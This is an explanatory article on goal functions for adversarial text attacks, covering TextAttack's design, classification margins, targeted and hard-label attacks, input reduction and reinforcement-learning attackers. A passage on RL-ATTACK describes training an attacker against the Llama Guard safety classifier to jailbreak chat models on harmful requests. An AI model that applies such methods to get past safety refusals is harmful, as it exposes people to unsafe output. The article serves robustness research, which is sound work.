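# Goal functions for adversarial text attacks on classifiers, text generators and sequence taggers

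## What a goal function is and how models share one

An adversarial text attack edits a piece of text until a language-processing model gets it wrong. The edits are slight and usually leave the meaning intact for a human reader, so the right answer stays the same. Researchers call the edited text an adversarial example and the model under attack the victim model. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rated the line "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier rated the line negative with 100% confidence.

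The idea of an adversarial attack came from image recognition, where an attacker can alter pixels imperceptibly. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* points out that text has no close equivalent, because two texts that are truly indistinguishable are the same text. Some attacks come close by inserting invisible characters or swapping letters for look-alikes, as the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes. An attack on text therefore needs explicit rules about how far an edit may go. It also needs a definition of what counts as the model going wrong, in a form that a program can check. This definition is the goal function, the part of an attack that takes the victim model's output and returns whether the attack has succeeded and a number for how close it has come.

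The meaning of "wrong" depends on what the model returns. The table shows invented outputs from three kinds of model for the same sentence.

| Model | Output type | Output for "Anna loved the film in Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier | Class probabilities | positive 0.98, negative 0.02 |
| English-to-French translator | Generated text | "Anna a adoré le film à Paris" |
| Named entity tagger | A label for each word | Anna: person; Paris: place; every other word: none |

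The classifier computes its probabilities from raw numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so logits of 3 and −1 become probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Some classifiers return only the predicted class, such as "positive". This output is called a hard label, and it gives an attacker much less information than logits or probabilities.

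To decide whether an output is wrong, a goal function compares it with a reference output, which can be the correct answer or the model's own answer to the unedited text. If a translation model already translates the unedited sentence badly, comparison with the correct translation credits the attack with that error, whereas comparison with the model's original translation measures only what the edits changed. In TextAttack, the open-source Python library that the 2020 paper introduced, the user supplies the reference with each text, as a class number for a classifier or a target string for a translation model.

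Attacks also differ in how choosy they are. An untargeted attack is satisfied with any wrong output. A targeted attack is satisfied only with an output that the attacker has chosen in advance. For a classifier with two classes the distinction vanishes, since there is only one wrong answer to choose. For a translator it is large. Roth and colleagues retell a targeted attack on an English-to-German system in which the attacker wanted the temperature "22C" to appear in the translation. Changing "100F" to "102F" in the English was enough: the German version then warned of 22C. (The edit does alter the meaning a little, and a strict rule about preserving meaning would have thrown it out.)

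### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every such attack into four parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. The transformation proposes edited versions of a text, for example every version with one word replaced by a synonym. The constraints limit which edits are allowed, such as by capping the share of words changed or setting a minimum similarity in meaning. The search method decides which edits to try and which to build on. In TextFooler, the transformation takes substitutes from a word embedding in which synonyms lie close together. Under its constraints, the new word must be close to the old one in that embedding and be the same part of speech, and the sentence must keep roughly its old meaning, as measured by a separate model. The goal is untargeted misclassification, and the search is greedy, starting with the words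 that matter most.

To attack the actor review, TextAttack first sends the unedited review to the victim model. If the model already gets it wrong, the program marks the text as skipped. Otherwise, the search method deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's output changes. Suppose deleting "perfect" changes it most. The transformation then proposes substitutes, such as "flawless", "ideal" and "spotless", and the constraints discard any that stray too far from the original. The search method passes the rest to the goal function, which queries the victim model with each one, computes a score and applies the success test. If a substitute passes, the attack ends. If none does, the search keeps the substitute with the highest score and repeats the process with the next most important word, until an edit succeeds, the words run out or the attack reaches its query limit.

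Nearly all contact with the victim model goes through the goal function. The exceptions are attacks that use the model's internals, such as its gradients, which measure how sensitive its error is to each word. Queries take up most of the running time, so the library stores the model's outputs and reuses them. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in a companion paper also titled *TextAttack*, report that a genetic algorithm, which produces new candidate texts from old ones, made an average of 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were for texts the model had already processed.

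### Why a search needs a score as well as a test

A goal function does two things, both listed in TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*. It sets the conditions under which an attack succeeds (the success test, which has a yes-or-no result), and it supplies the number that the search tries to raise (the score). TextAttack's *GoalFunctionResult class* has separate fields for the attack's status and the score.

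For an untargeted attack on a classifier, the test is whether the model no longer predicts the correct class, and the score is one minus the probability of that class. On the actor review, the score starts at 0.01 and ends close to 1. Suppose two substitutes both fail the test, but one leaves the probability of the positive class at 0.99 and the other lowers it to 0.60. Only their scores, 0.01 and 0.40, show that the second edit is worth building on.

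This would be unnecessary if an attacker could try every edited version of a text. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of *W* words, each with *T* possible substitutes, has (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 edited versions. The "+ 1" accounts for leaving a word unchanged, and the "− 1" excludes the original text. With ten substitutes per word, a five-word text has 161,050 edited versions, which a patient attacker could test, but a twenty-word text has about 6.7 × 10^20, too many for anyone to test.

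A score cuts this down by letting the search keep good edits early. Plain greedy search tries every substitute at every position, keeps the single best, and repeats from the edited text, so the number of queries grows with *W*² × *T*, which is on the order of 4,000 for the twenty-word text. Ranking the words by importance first and visiting each only once reduces the growth to *W* × *T*, or about 200. Beam search uses more queries because it keeps several of the best texts at each round, in case the one with the highest score does not lead to a successful attack.

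Yoo and colleagues measured how using fewer queries affects an attack's success rate. They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, drawing substitutes from a lexical database called HowNet. Greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of the reviews, averaging 3,668 queries. Beam search with a beam of eight texts succeeded on 95.6%, averaging 19,810 queries. Ranking words by the effect of deleting them succeeded on 91.9%, averaging 364 queries.

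They also ran the faster search with the words in random order, and its success rate fell to 72.3%. However, how much the score helps in choosing where to edit depends on the substitutes available. With synonyms from WordNet, another lexical database, the ranked search succeeded on 54.3% of the reviews and the random-order search on 53.9%. Even the random-order search used the score to pick the best substitute for each word, so neither comparison shows how an attack would perform without a score.

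A goal function can also do only one of the two jobs. If a TextAttack user declares a goal "maximizable", no result counts as a success, and the search keeps raising the score until it runs out of edits or queries. If the victim model returns only hard labels, the goal function has a clear test for success but no informative score, because the label doesn't show how close an edit came to changing it.

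### One goal for many models

Morris, Yoo and Qi wanted users to be able to attack their own models, built with any software. Their library originally took a model and its tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a model processes), inspected both, and tried to work out how to feed one to the other, partly by seeing which errors came up. "It was ugly, but it worked", they write, until they had too many unusual cases to handle. Some models took plain strings and had no tokenizer, while others expected a table of data.

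Their replacement was the model wrapper, a thin layer of code around each model with a single function that takes a list of texts and returns a list of predictions. The wrapper handles tokenizing, batching and everything else specific to the model, so the rest of the attack doesn't have to. The model can even run on a different machine. One of the wrappers now in TextAttack sends each text to a web address and converts the reply into class scores.

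Because the goal function has no access to the model, it can depend only on the form of the predictions. The library has a general goal-function class with two subclasses, one for models that return a probability for each label and one for models that return text. Each specific goal belongs to one of these families. Morris, Yoo and Qi give the example of a goal that tries to minimise BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. This goal needs only a string from the victim model, so it can be used to attack a German translator, a Korean translator or a program that summarises news stories.

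The two 2020 papers give different references for this goal. Morris, Yoo and Qi compare the attacked output with the correct output, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with the model's original output. The two goals are close for a good translator but differ for a poor one, for the reason given above.

The same separation lets the other parts of an attack be reused on different kinds of model. Morris and colleagues note that a researcher can adapt TextFooler to attack a translation model by writing only a translation goal, keeping the synonyms, constraints and search as they are. Their library already had a similar example in its version of Seq2Sick, an attack on text generators. This version uses the same source of synonyms and the same ranked greedy search as TextFooler, but it has fewer constraints and its goal is to change every word of the output.

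With this design, all models with the same output type can share one goal function. The design doesn't provide a single formula for all output types, and it is hard to see how one could work, since "one minus the probability of the correct class" has no value for a French sentence and a pair of probabilities contains no word sequences to count. But every goal function takes text and returns a status and a score. That is enough for a search method, which can raise the score without information about how it was computed.

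Models with the same output type can share a goal function only if their wrappers return output in the form it expects. Many text generators, run in the ordinary way, return logits over their whole vocabulary, which breaks a goal function that expects a string. TextAttack's wrapper for models from Hugging Face, a company that distributes pretrained models, therefore has to make such a model generate a whole sequence and then convert it to text. If neither the user nor the model's own settings give a maximum length, generation stops at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). An output cut off there would get a poor BLEU score against a sixty-word reference even before the attacker changed the input, so an attack could look successful because of the default limit. A comment in the code warns users who compare outputs with long references to set the limit themselves.

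In 2020, Morris, Yoo and Qi explained the string-based goal and added that similar ones "can be designed for other output formats, like classification models or sentence taggers". TextAttack already had three goals for classifiers, but none of the five goals that Morris and colleagues list was for taggers, which label each word. The library has since gained a goal for named entity recognition. It expects a list of predicted entities, each with a confidence score, so it could not have reused the code for the classifier or text-generation goals. One ready-made attack, bad-characters, now offers a choice of seven goals covering all three output types. TextAttack's documentation describes every other ready-made attack in the library as "locked to one task and one goal function".

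Researchers can share a way of plugging in goals without agreeing on which goal to use. Roth and colleagues found in 2021 that attacks on text generators, unlike attacks on classifiers, had "no standardised adversary goals", and the later version of their survey keeps that judgement. They sort the generator goals into two groups. Untargeted attacks aim to lower the quality of the output on some metric, which varies from paper to paper. Targeted attacks aim to change one particular word of the output, change every word, replace certain words with certain others, make chosen words appear anywhere, or find a wrong input that yields a given output, and each of these goals needs its own objective. The grouping is a little inconsistent, since an attack that changes every word to any other word has no chosen output and would be untargeted by the usual definition. The survey has no group for attacks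 on taggers.

The ready-made attacks in the library's first paper show the same imbalance. Thirteen of the sixteen attacks that Morris and colleagues tabulate have untargeted misclassification as a goal, so their success rates measure the same event, even if their constraints differ. Only two attack text generators. One minimises BLEU and the other aims to change every word of the output, so their success rates are not comparable.

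## Goals for models that return class probabilities

Untargeted misclassification, the goal of thirteen of those sixteen attacks, takes only a few lines of code when the model returns class probabilities. TextAttack scores it as 1 − *p*(correct), where *p*(correct) is the probability of the correct class. The wrapper may return either probabilities or logits, so TextAttack first checks whether each text's numbers sum to 1 and applies softmax if they don't.

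An attack usually succeeds when the predicted class changes, but the user can instead have it succeed once *p*(correct) drops below a chosen ceiling. With two classes, a ceiling of 0.1 requires a confident mistake, because the wrong class must have a probability above 0.9. With a ceiling above 0.5, an attack can succeed while the model still gives the right answer. This can do harm if a service acts automatically on confident answers and sends the rest to a person, because reviewers get extra work. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists that extra work among an attacker's possible aims. The paper studies typed decision models, which answer a question with a probability, an option or a level on a scale instead of text. With the service's confidence threshold at 0.8, the paper's attacks diverted to a person 41.3% of the decisions that the service would otherwise have carried out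 automatically. This was a side effect, because the searches aimed for wrong answers rather than low confidence.

Some models return a single number, such as the probability that a statement is true, instead of a probability for each class. For these models, TextAttack's score is the distance between the number and the reference value, and the attack succeeds when the distance reaches 0.5. Hu and colleagues use the same threshold for yes-or-no questions, and they count a predicted level on a scale as wrong when it is off by more than half a level. A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes less sense on other scales. If a model grades essays out of 100, a change from 60.4 to 61.0 would count as a successful attack.

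In TextAttack's code this branch seldom works, because the library first checks whether the model's outputs sum to 1. A single output of 0.3 fails that check, so the library applies softmax to it. The softmax of a single number *z* is *e*^*z* / *e*^*z*, which is always 1. If the reference is 1, the score stays at 0 whatever the attacker does. If the reference is 0, the distance is 1 before any edit, and the library skips the text as already wrong. The output avoids softmax only if the wrapper returns it in a flat list for a single text, since the code that reshapes such a list bypasses the check. Anyone attacking a model of this kind in batches has to override the check.

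### Where the score and the success test disagree

With three or more classes, one edit can score higher than another and still be further from success. This can happen when the model still gives the correct class the highest probability after either edit.

| Output | 1 − *p*(correct) | Best rival minus correct class | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.10 | no |
| 0.48, 0.52, 0.00 | 0.52 | +0.04 | yes |

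The edit that scores 0.52 changes the prediction because all the probability it removes from the correct class goes to one rival. The edit that scores 0.60 removes more but splits it between two rivals, and neither overtakes the correct class.

The range of scores where this can happen depends on the number of classes, *k*. The correct class always has the highest probability if its probability is above 1/2, and never does if its probability is below 1/*k*. An attack that scores below 0.5 therefore always fails and one that scores above 1 − 1/*k* always succeeds, but one that scores in between can do either. That range runs from 0.5 to 0.67 for three classes and from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten.

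The disagreement never produces a false success, because the test runs separately, but it can mislead the search. A search that examined only the highest-scoring edit in each round would build on the 0.60 edit and miss one that had already succeeded. The effect is probably small against a very confident classifier, whose output may jump across the range with one edit.

With two classes, the range shrinks to a single value and the problem disappears. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used the library's default goal with a genetic algorithm to attack classifiers that choose between negative and positive. They describe the attack as reducing the difference between the two class scores. For two probabilities, this difference is 2*p*(correct) − 1, which ranks edits exactly as 1 − *p*(correct) does.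 In the best case, their attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, whereas an earlier attack called BAE left it at 27.6%, but their attack changed nearly twice as many words as BAE.

Two scores that rank edits identically lead a greedy search to the same choices, but they can lead a genetic algorithm to different results. Singh and colleagues randomly choose which edited texts to combine, with probabilities set by a softmax over the scores. Two texts scoring 0.9 and 0.4 would have odds of about 62 to 38. Scoring each text by the difference between its two class scores would double the gap between the texts and make the odds about 73 to 27.

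### The margin

The last numerical column of the table suggests fixing this by scoring each edit on its margin, which is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the correct class. The margin is negative while the correct class leads and positive once a wrong class overtakes it and the attack succeeds, so a higher score always means that an edit is closer to success or further past it.

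Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, use the margin as both the score and the success test. Their attack on text and protein classifiers raises the margin until it reaches 0, then looks for versions closer to the original that keep it at 0 or above, so a tie counts as a success. They compute the margin from logits, while *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) uses log-probabilities. The two margins are equal because softmax divides *e*^logit by the same sum for every class, and that sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. A margin between plain probabilities has the same sign but a different size.

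The 2024 paper reverses the sign of the margin and minimizes it as a loss with a floor at zero, so the loss cannot fall further once the predicted class has changed. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) adds a constant, κ, that keeps the loss above zero until the wrong class leads by κ. Both losses come from an attack on image classifiers that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017.

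Hu and colleagues use the margin for multiple-choice questions, and their search stops only when the margin is 0.1 past the boundary on the wrong side. Their main victim model, Jev, can return different decisions for identical requests, so a barely wrong answer might become correct when the request is repeated. They also rank candidates first by whether the answer is wrong and then by the loss. This rule would also at least partly fix 1 − *p*(correct), because a failed edit could never rank above a successful one.

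Their results give some idea of how much this feedback helps a search. On a sample of 465 pairs of a question and an attack method, a single proposed edit flipped 13.1% of decisions, while the search flipped 43.2%. The search also makes many more attempts, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the score.

### Targeted goals

For a targeted attack, the score in TextAttack is the probability of the target class, and the attack succeeds when that class has the highest probability. The attack also counts as successful if the correct class is the target class, whatever the model predicts. The library's API reference mentions this condition only under the strict form of the goal. The condition is probably there for convenience, since someone who wants every review in a dataset classified as positive has nothing to attack in the reviews that really are positive. TextAttack normally skips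 a text whose goal is already complete, so these reviews drop out of the results.

If the user turns skipping off, texts already in the target class count as successes and inflate the success rate. Suppose a dataset has 900 texts in three equal classes, and an attack really works on 180 of the 600 texts outside the target class, or 30%. With skipping off, the 300 texts in the target class count too, and the rate rises to 480 out of 900, or 53%. TextAttack turns skipping off by default in bad-characters, the ready-made attack with a choice of seven goals.

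The strict form of the goal in TextAttack removes the extra condition, so the attack succeeds only if the model predicts the target class. This is a better test of the model's prediction, but the success rate still counts some correct predictions as successes, because the target is the correct class for some texts. If the model classifies 270 of those 300 texts correctly, the rate is still 450 out of 900, or 50%. To measure how often the attack causes errors, the user has to exclude all 300.

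The targeted score, like the untargeted one, can be higher for an output that fails the success test than for one that passes. With the target class listed first, an output of (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores 0.45 and fails, while (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) scores 0.40 and succeeds. The bonus form in TextAttack adds 1 to the score when the target class has the highest probability, and the attack succeeds when the score is at least 1. The two outputs then score 0.45 and 1.40, so the successful one ranks higher. A failed edit can't reach 1, because a class without the highest probability has a probability below 1.

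Even with the bonus, failed edits are ranked only by the probability of the target class, so the score doesn't measure how far an edit is from succeeding. If the target class is listed first, an output of (0.40, 0.60, 0.00) scores higher than (0.35, 0.36, 0.29), although the target class trails by 0.20 in the first output and by only 0.01 in the second. *BlackboxBench* (2023) gives a targeted margin alongside the untargeted one. This margin is the highest probability among the other classes minus the probability of the target class, and the attacker tries to reduce it to zero. It would rank the two outputs the other way.

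### Summing the logits

The logit-sum goal in TextAttack scores an input as minus the sum of all the model's logits, so the search looks for inputs that lower the total. It uses neither a correct class nor a target, and the code leaves out the softmax step. According to the documentation, the goal is meant to suppress the model's overall confidence.

The negative sum of the outputs is a poor measure of confidence for an ordinary classifier. If the wrapper returns softmax probabilities, they always sum to 1, so every edit scores −1 and the search cannot rank them. If it returns logits, the score can change while the probabilities stay the same, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which the sum doesn't measure. For example, logits of 3 and −1 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. Subtracting 2 from both logits leaves those probabilities unchanged but raises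 the score from −2 to 2.

The logit-sum goal makes more sense for a model that gives several independent yes-or-no answers. A toxicity classifier, for example, might have separate labels for "toxic", "insult" and "threat", and a comment can have any number of them. Such a model typically converts each logit *z* to a probability separately, as 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*), so a lower logit always means a lower probability for that label. The other classification goals would distort this output. Independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 don't sum to 1, so the shared check would turn them into 0.52 and 0.48. TextAttack recommends the logit-sum goal for toxic-comment detection in bad-characters.

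Even there, the sum can reward useless changes. Moving "threat" from −6 to −12 adds 6 to the score, although the model already gave that label a probability of only 0.2%, while "insult" can stay at 2, a probability of 88%. Success is tested separately. The user can set a limit for the sum, but by default the attack succeeds when the first logit falls below 0.5, regardless of the others. If the outputs are logits, as the documentation specifies, 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%, so a model with a 50% threshold would still label the comment toxic. An attacker who sees only which labels apply can instead minimise the overlap with the original set, as in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025).

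### Keeping the label while removing the words

The aim of the goals so far is to change the model's output under constraints that preserve the text's meaning. Input reduction removes words until little meaning is left, and is meant to keep the output the same. The model errs by still giving an answer when the text no longer supports one.

The method comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They measured each word's importance by how much the probability of the original prediction falls without it, which they approximated with gradients. They then repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same, using beam search to find shorter results. In one example, they reduced a question about a passage on Nikola Tesla from "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did".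 The question-answering model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In TextAttack, the goal succeeds if the model still predicts the correct class and the text has no more than a set number of words, which is one by default. If the prediction changes, the score is 0. Otherwise, for a text that has gone from *n*₀ words to *n*, the score is

(*n*₀ − *n*) / *n*₀ + *p*(correct) / *n*₀,

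up to a maximum of 1. Removing a word adds 1/*n*₀, and the probability term can't exceed 1/*n*₀, so confidence acts only as a tiebreaker between texts of the same length. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. They reduced "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction, with its confidence down from 0.977 to 0.706. Applied to that seven-word sentence, the formula gives 0.14 before the reduction and 0.96 after it.

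The success test doesn't check whether a person could still answer. The review "Perfect performance by the actor" could shrink to "Perfect" and remain positive, and the attack would succeed even though the model's prediction was correct. Feng and colleagues therefore gave the reduced inputs to crowd workers. On reading-comprehension questions, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On questions about images, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% where one sentence followed from the other, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% where one neither followed from nor contradicted the other. That small drop is weak evidence of a model error, since a sentence stripped of its content may really be neutral.

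Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to give low-confidence predictions on nonsense. They trained the models further with an added objective that favoured evenly spread probabilities on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average length of a reduced question about a passage rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" The average length rose less for pairs of sentences (from 1.50 to 2.20) and for questions about images (from 2.30 to 2.87).

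### The fall in confidence as a training signal

Attackers can also use a score to train a model to produce better edits. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward for what it produces. The reward was the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct class, up to a fixed maximum, or zero if the paraphrase broke any constraint. The first constraints still let the model soften a sentence by adding a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", so the researchers banned such additions, along with large changes in length.

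Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use the same signal to train an attacker that replaces individual tokens. The attacker is a BERT model that proposes replacements, with only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters open to training. During training it changes tokens at random positions, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat replacements that earned a high one. Chen and colleagues tried three rewards, based on the victim model's confidence in the correct class before and after the edit:

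- A: confidence before minus confidence after.
- B: the same fall passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- C: the fall multiplied by the confidence before.

For a single text, A ranks edits the same way as 1 − *p*(correct), because the confidence before the edit is fixed. The three rewards differ in how much each edit counts in training. Under C, a 0.3 fall in confidence gives a reward of 0.27 if the model began at 0.9 and 0.15 if it began at 0.5. Under B, an edit that leaves confidence unchanged gets 0.5, and one that raises it gets at least 0.27. Chen and colleagues describe B as penalising edits that raise confidence, but their training formula subtracts no baseline, so it still slightly favours such edits.

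A separate term can reward similarity in meaning to the original text. They tested all three rewards with eleven weights for this term and three limits on the number of changed tokens, for 99 combinations. No reward was consistently better than the others. They chose reward A, with no weight on similarity and a limit of three changed tokens.

The trained attacker searches much like TextFooler, but tries replacements only at the few positions that matter most. Chen and colleagues tested it on BERT classifiers for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, changing the final full stop to a "g", so that the sentence ended in "peopleg", moved the model from 92% confidence in the right answer to 58% in a wrong one. The table gives the accuracy left after each attack, with the average number of queries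 in brackets. SNLI and MNLI are standard datasets for this task, and BERT-ATTACK is an earlier attack that takes its substitutes from BERT.

| Attack | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| Same attacker, untrained | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |

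Training helped, but the untrained attacker was already strong, so the reward explains only part of RL-ATTACK's lead over the older attacks. RL-ATTACK also has no grammar constraint, whereas TextFooler has to use synonyms of the same part of speech and so could not have produced a non-word like "peopleg".

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on chat models, using harmful requests that the models should refuse. They computed the reward from Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, because querying the chat models throughout training would have cost more. The attacker learned to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label for a *prompt*, but the attack succeeds only if a judge finds the chat model's *response* unsafe.

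The gains were smaller. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, 82.0% of Llama 2 7B's responses were still safe after the trained attacker's attack, compared with 87.0% after the untrained attacker's. The figures were 11.5% and 15.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 92.6% and 97.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. With OpenAI's moderation service as the judge, the trained attacker again did better on all three models, but the figures for GPT-5.4-mini were close, at 84.0% and 84.4%. Of the six gaps, only the one for GPT-3.5-Turbo under the moderation service, 42.0% against 61.5%, is more than twice the trained attacker's standard error. Chen and colleagues did not test stronger commercial models, because providers might have banned their accounts for sending harmful prompts.

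## Goals for models that return labels without probabilities

When the victim model returns only a label, one minus the probability of the correct class no longer works as a score. An attacker can at most treat the label "positive" as a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. TextAttack accepts this output because the numbers sum to 1, but the score is then 0 for every edit that fails and 1 for every edit that succeeds. Ranking words by how much the score changes when each is deleted also fails, because deleting one word seldom changes the label. Nearly all the words tie at 0, so the ranking gives no basis for choosing which to edit first.

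TextAttack has a goal for hard labels. According to its description in the library, this goal tries to maximise semantic similarity, but the code never computes a similarity. For an ordinary classifier, the score and the success test are the same as in the untargeted goal, so the score is just as flat.

### Starting from an edit that already works

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got a usable score by measuring the input instead of the output. They look for the edited text *x*′ that solves

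maximise *S*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*),

where *F* is the victim model's label and *S* is the similarity in meaning to the original text *x*, as estimated by a separate sentence encoder. They also write this as a single score, which equals *S*(*x*, *x*′) if the label has changed and −∞ if it hasn't. Among failed edits, this score is as flat as the old one. It varies only among edits that have already changed the label, so the search has to begin with one of those.

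The attack has three steps:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the words.
2. It puts original words back, starting with the ones that bring the text closest to the original, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. A genetic algorithm restores more words or swaps in closer synonyms, and discards any version that the victim model labels correctly.

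On IMDB film reviews, with BERT as the victim model, the first step alone changed 20.1% of the words and left a similarity of 0.60. Adding the second step improved these figures to 6.0% and 0.80, and the full attack reached 3.1% and 0.89. Keeping changes small is harder in short texts. On SNLI, where texts average eight words, the full attack still changed 16.7% of the words and reached a similarity of only 0.45.

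The attack often did better than TextFooler, which uses the probabilities. It cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90% to 1.1%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, and changed about half as many words. On SNLI, TextFooler did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 4.0% compared with 5.2%. The attack probably did better overall because TextFooler stops at its first success, whereas this attack starts from a successful edit and uses its remaining queries to make that edit smaller. This can take many queries, because replacing a single word in the third step can mean testing 50 synonyms on the victim model.

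The similarity score affects the success rate only indirectly. It can't make an attack succeed if the first step never changes the label. But Maheshwary and colleagues discard examples with more than 25% of the words changed, and the later steps bring some examples back under that limit.

*TextDecepter* (2020) keeps similarity as a constraint and accepts any text above a minimum similarity. It also sends the victim model each sentence of a text separately to find which sentences get the same label as the whole text.

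### Working within a small query budget

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, keep the same formulation and add a limit on queries. Their attack starts from the same kind of random edit. It then repeatedly proposes a new synonym at one of the changed positions and decides, before querying the victim model, whether the result is worth a query. The decision compares the proposed text with the current one, mainly on

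π(*x*′) = *A*(*x*′) × *Q*(*x*′, *x*).

*Q* is the quality of the edit, a weighted sum of four measures: a low share of words changed (0.50), similarity in meaning (0.25), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10), which measures how improbable the wording is according to a language model. As printed, the perplexity term rises with perplexity, so it would slightly reward awkward text. This may be only a misprint, since LBA's examples have lower perplexity than those of competing hard-label attacks.

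*A* adds a little information about the model's output to the score. It is a softmax over counts of how often a change at each position has appeared in a text with the wrong label. Because the counts combine many labels, they have gradations that a single label lacks. With *A* in the formula, 28.84% of the accepted candidates had the wrong label, compared with 21.77% when candidates were accepted on quality alone.

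The table gives results on BERT under the smallest budgets that Guo and colleagues tested. The last three columns give the average share of words changed. TextHoaxer is an earlier hard-label attack.

| Dataset (queries allowed) | Success, TextFooler | Success, hard-label attacks | Maheshwary and colleagues | TextHoaxer | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (50) | 13.7% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
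| AG News (100) | 16.1% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| Yelp (200) | 32.2% | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| IMDB (400) | 40.3% | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 4.2% |

The hard-label attacks share one success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them all the same starting procedure, which determines whether an attack succeeds. LBA is better only in the quality of its edits. TextFooler has more information but runs out of queries because it uses one on every word before it changes anything. LBA also changed fewer words than the other hard-label attacks on chat models. With 50 queries per MR review, the hard-label attacks all succeeded on 71.7% of reviews against a small version of GPT-4o. LBA changed 19.8% of the words, while the next best attack changed 31.8%.

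A goal that scores the input relies heavily on its similarity measure, because a label change is an error only if the original label still fits the edited text. Ten volunteers labelled a sample of the edited texts. For LBA, they chose the original label for 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the much shorter MR reviews. Guo and colleagues give no human figure for unedited reviews, so some of that gap may be ordinary disagreement. However, GPT-4o's accuracy on MR was 91.5% before any edits and 66.2% on LBA's examples. The edits may have fooled GPT-4o too, but together the two checks suggest that a fair number of the attacks counted as successes on short reviews changed the text's meaning, so the new label was correct. Some edits are plainly odd, such as LBA's change of "top notch" service to "top buttocks" service in a restaurant review.

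### Asking the model how sure it is

If the victim is a chat model, an attacker can ask it to state its confidence and use the answers to estimate the missing probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) prompts the model for several guesses at the label, then asks how confident it is in each, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". More confident guesses add more weight to their class, and each class's share of the total weight is used as its probability. The attack can then start from the original text and lower the estimated probability of the currently predicted class.

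In one example, Llama 3 8B classifies a review that calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the estimated probability of negative from 0.13 to 0.33, but the label stayed positive, so an attacker who could see only labels would have had no sign that the edit helped. Then changing "look" to "heed" raised the probability to 0.78 and flipped the label.

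The attack succeeded on 19.7% of film-review sentences, compared with 9.7% for SSPAttack, which starts from a heavily edited text and works back toward the original. On news topics the figures were 30.7% and 26.7%, and on yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, 45.7% and 29.7%. The largest gain came on the reasoning questions, where the model's stated confidence was worst at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A search may only need the confidence to fall when an edit to a text brings the model closer to changing its answer, even if the confidence is inaccurate across different texts.

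### When the answer is a set of labels

A model that tags emotions can return several labels, so an attacker has to decide which changes to the labels count as success. Suppose the model returns {joy, love} for the original text. The table applies two success tests and two graded measures to four outputs the model might return after an edit.

| New output | Set changed | Nothing shared | Share of original labels lost | 1 − F1 |
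|---|---|---|---|---|
| {joy} | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| {joy, anger} | yes | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {joy, love, surprise} | yes | no | 0 | 0.20 |
| {anger} | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

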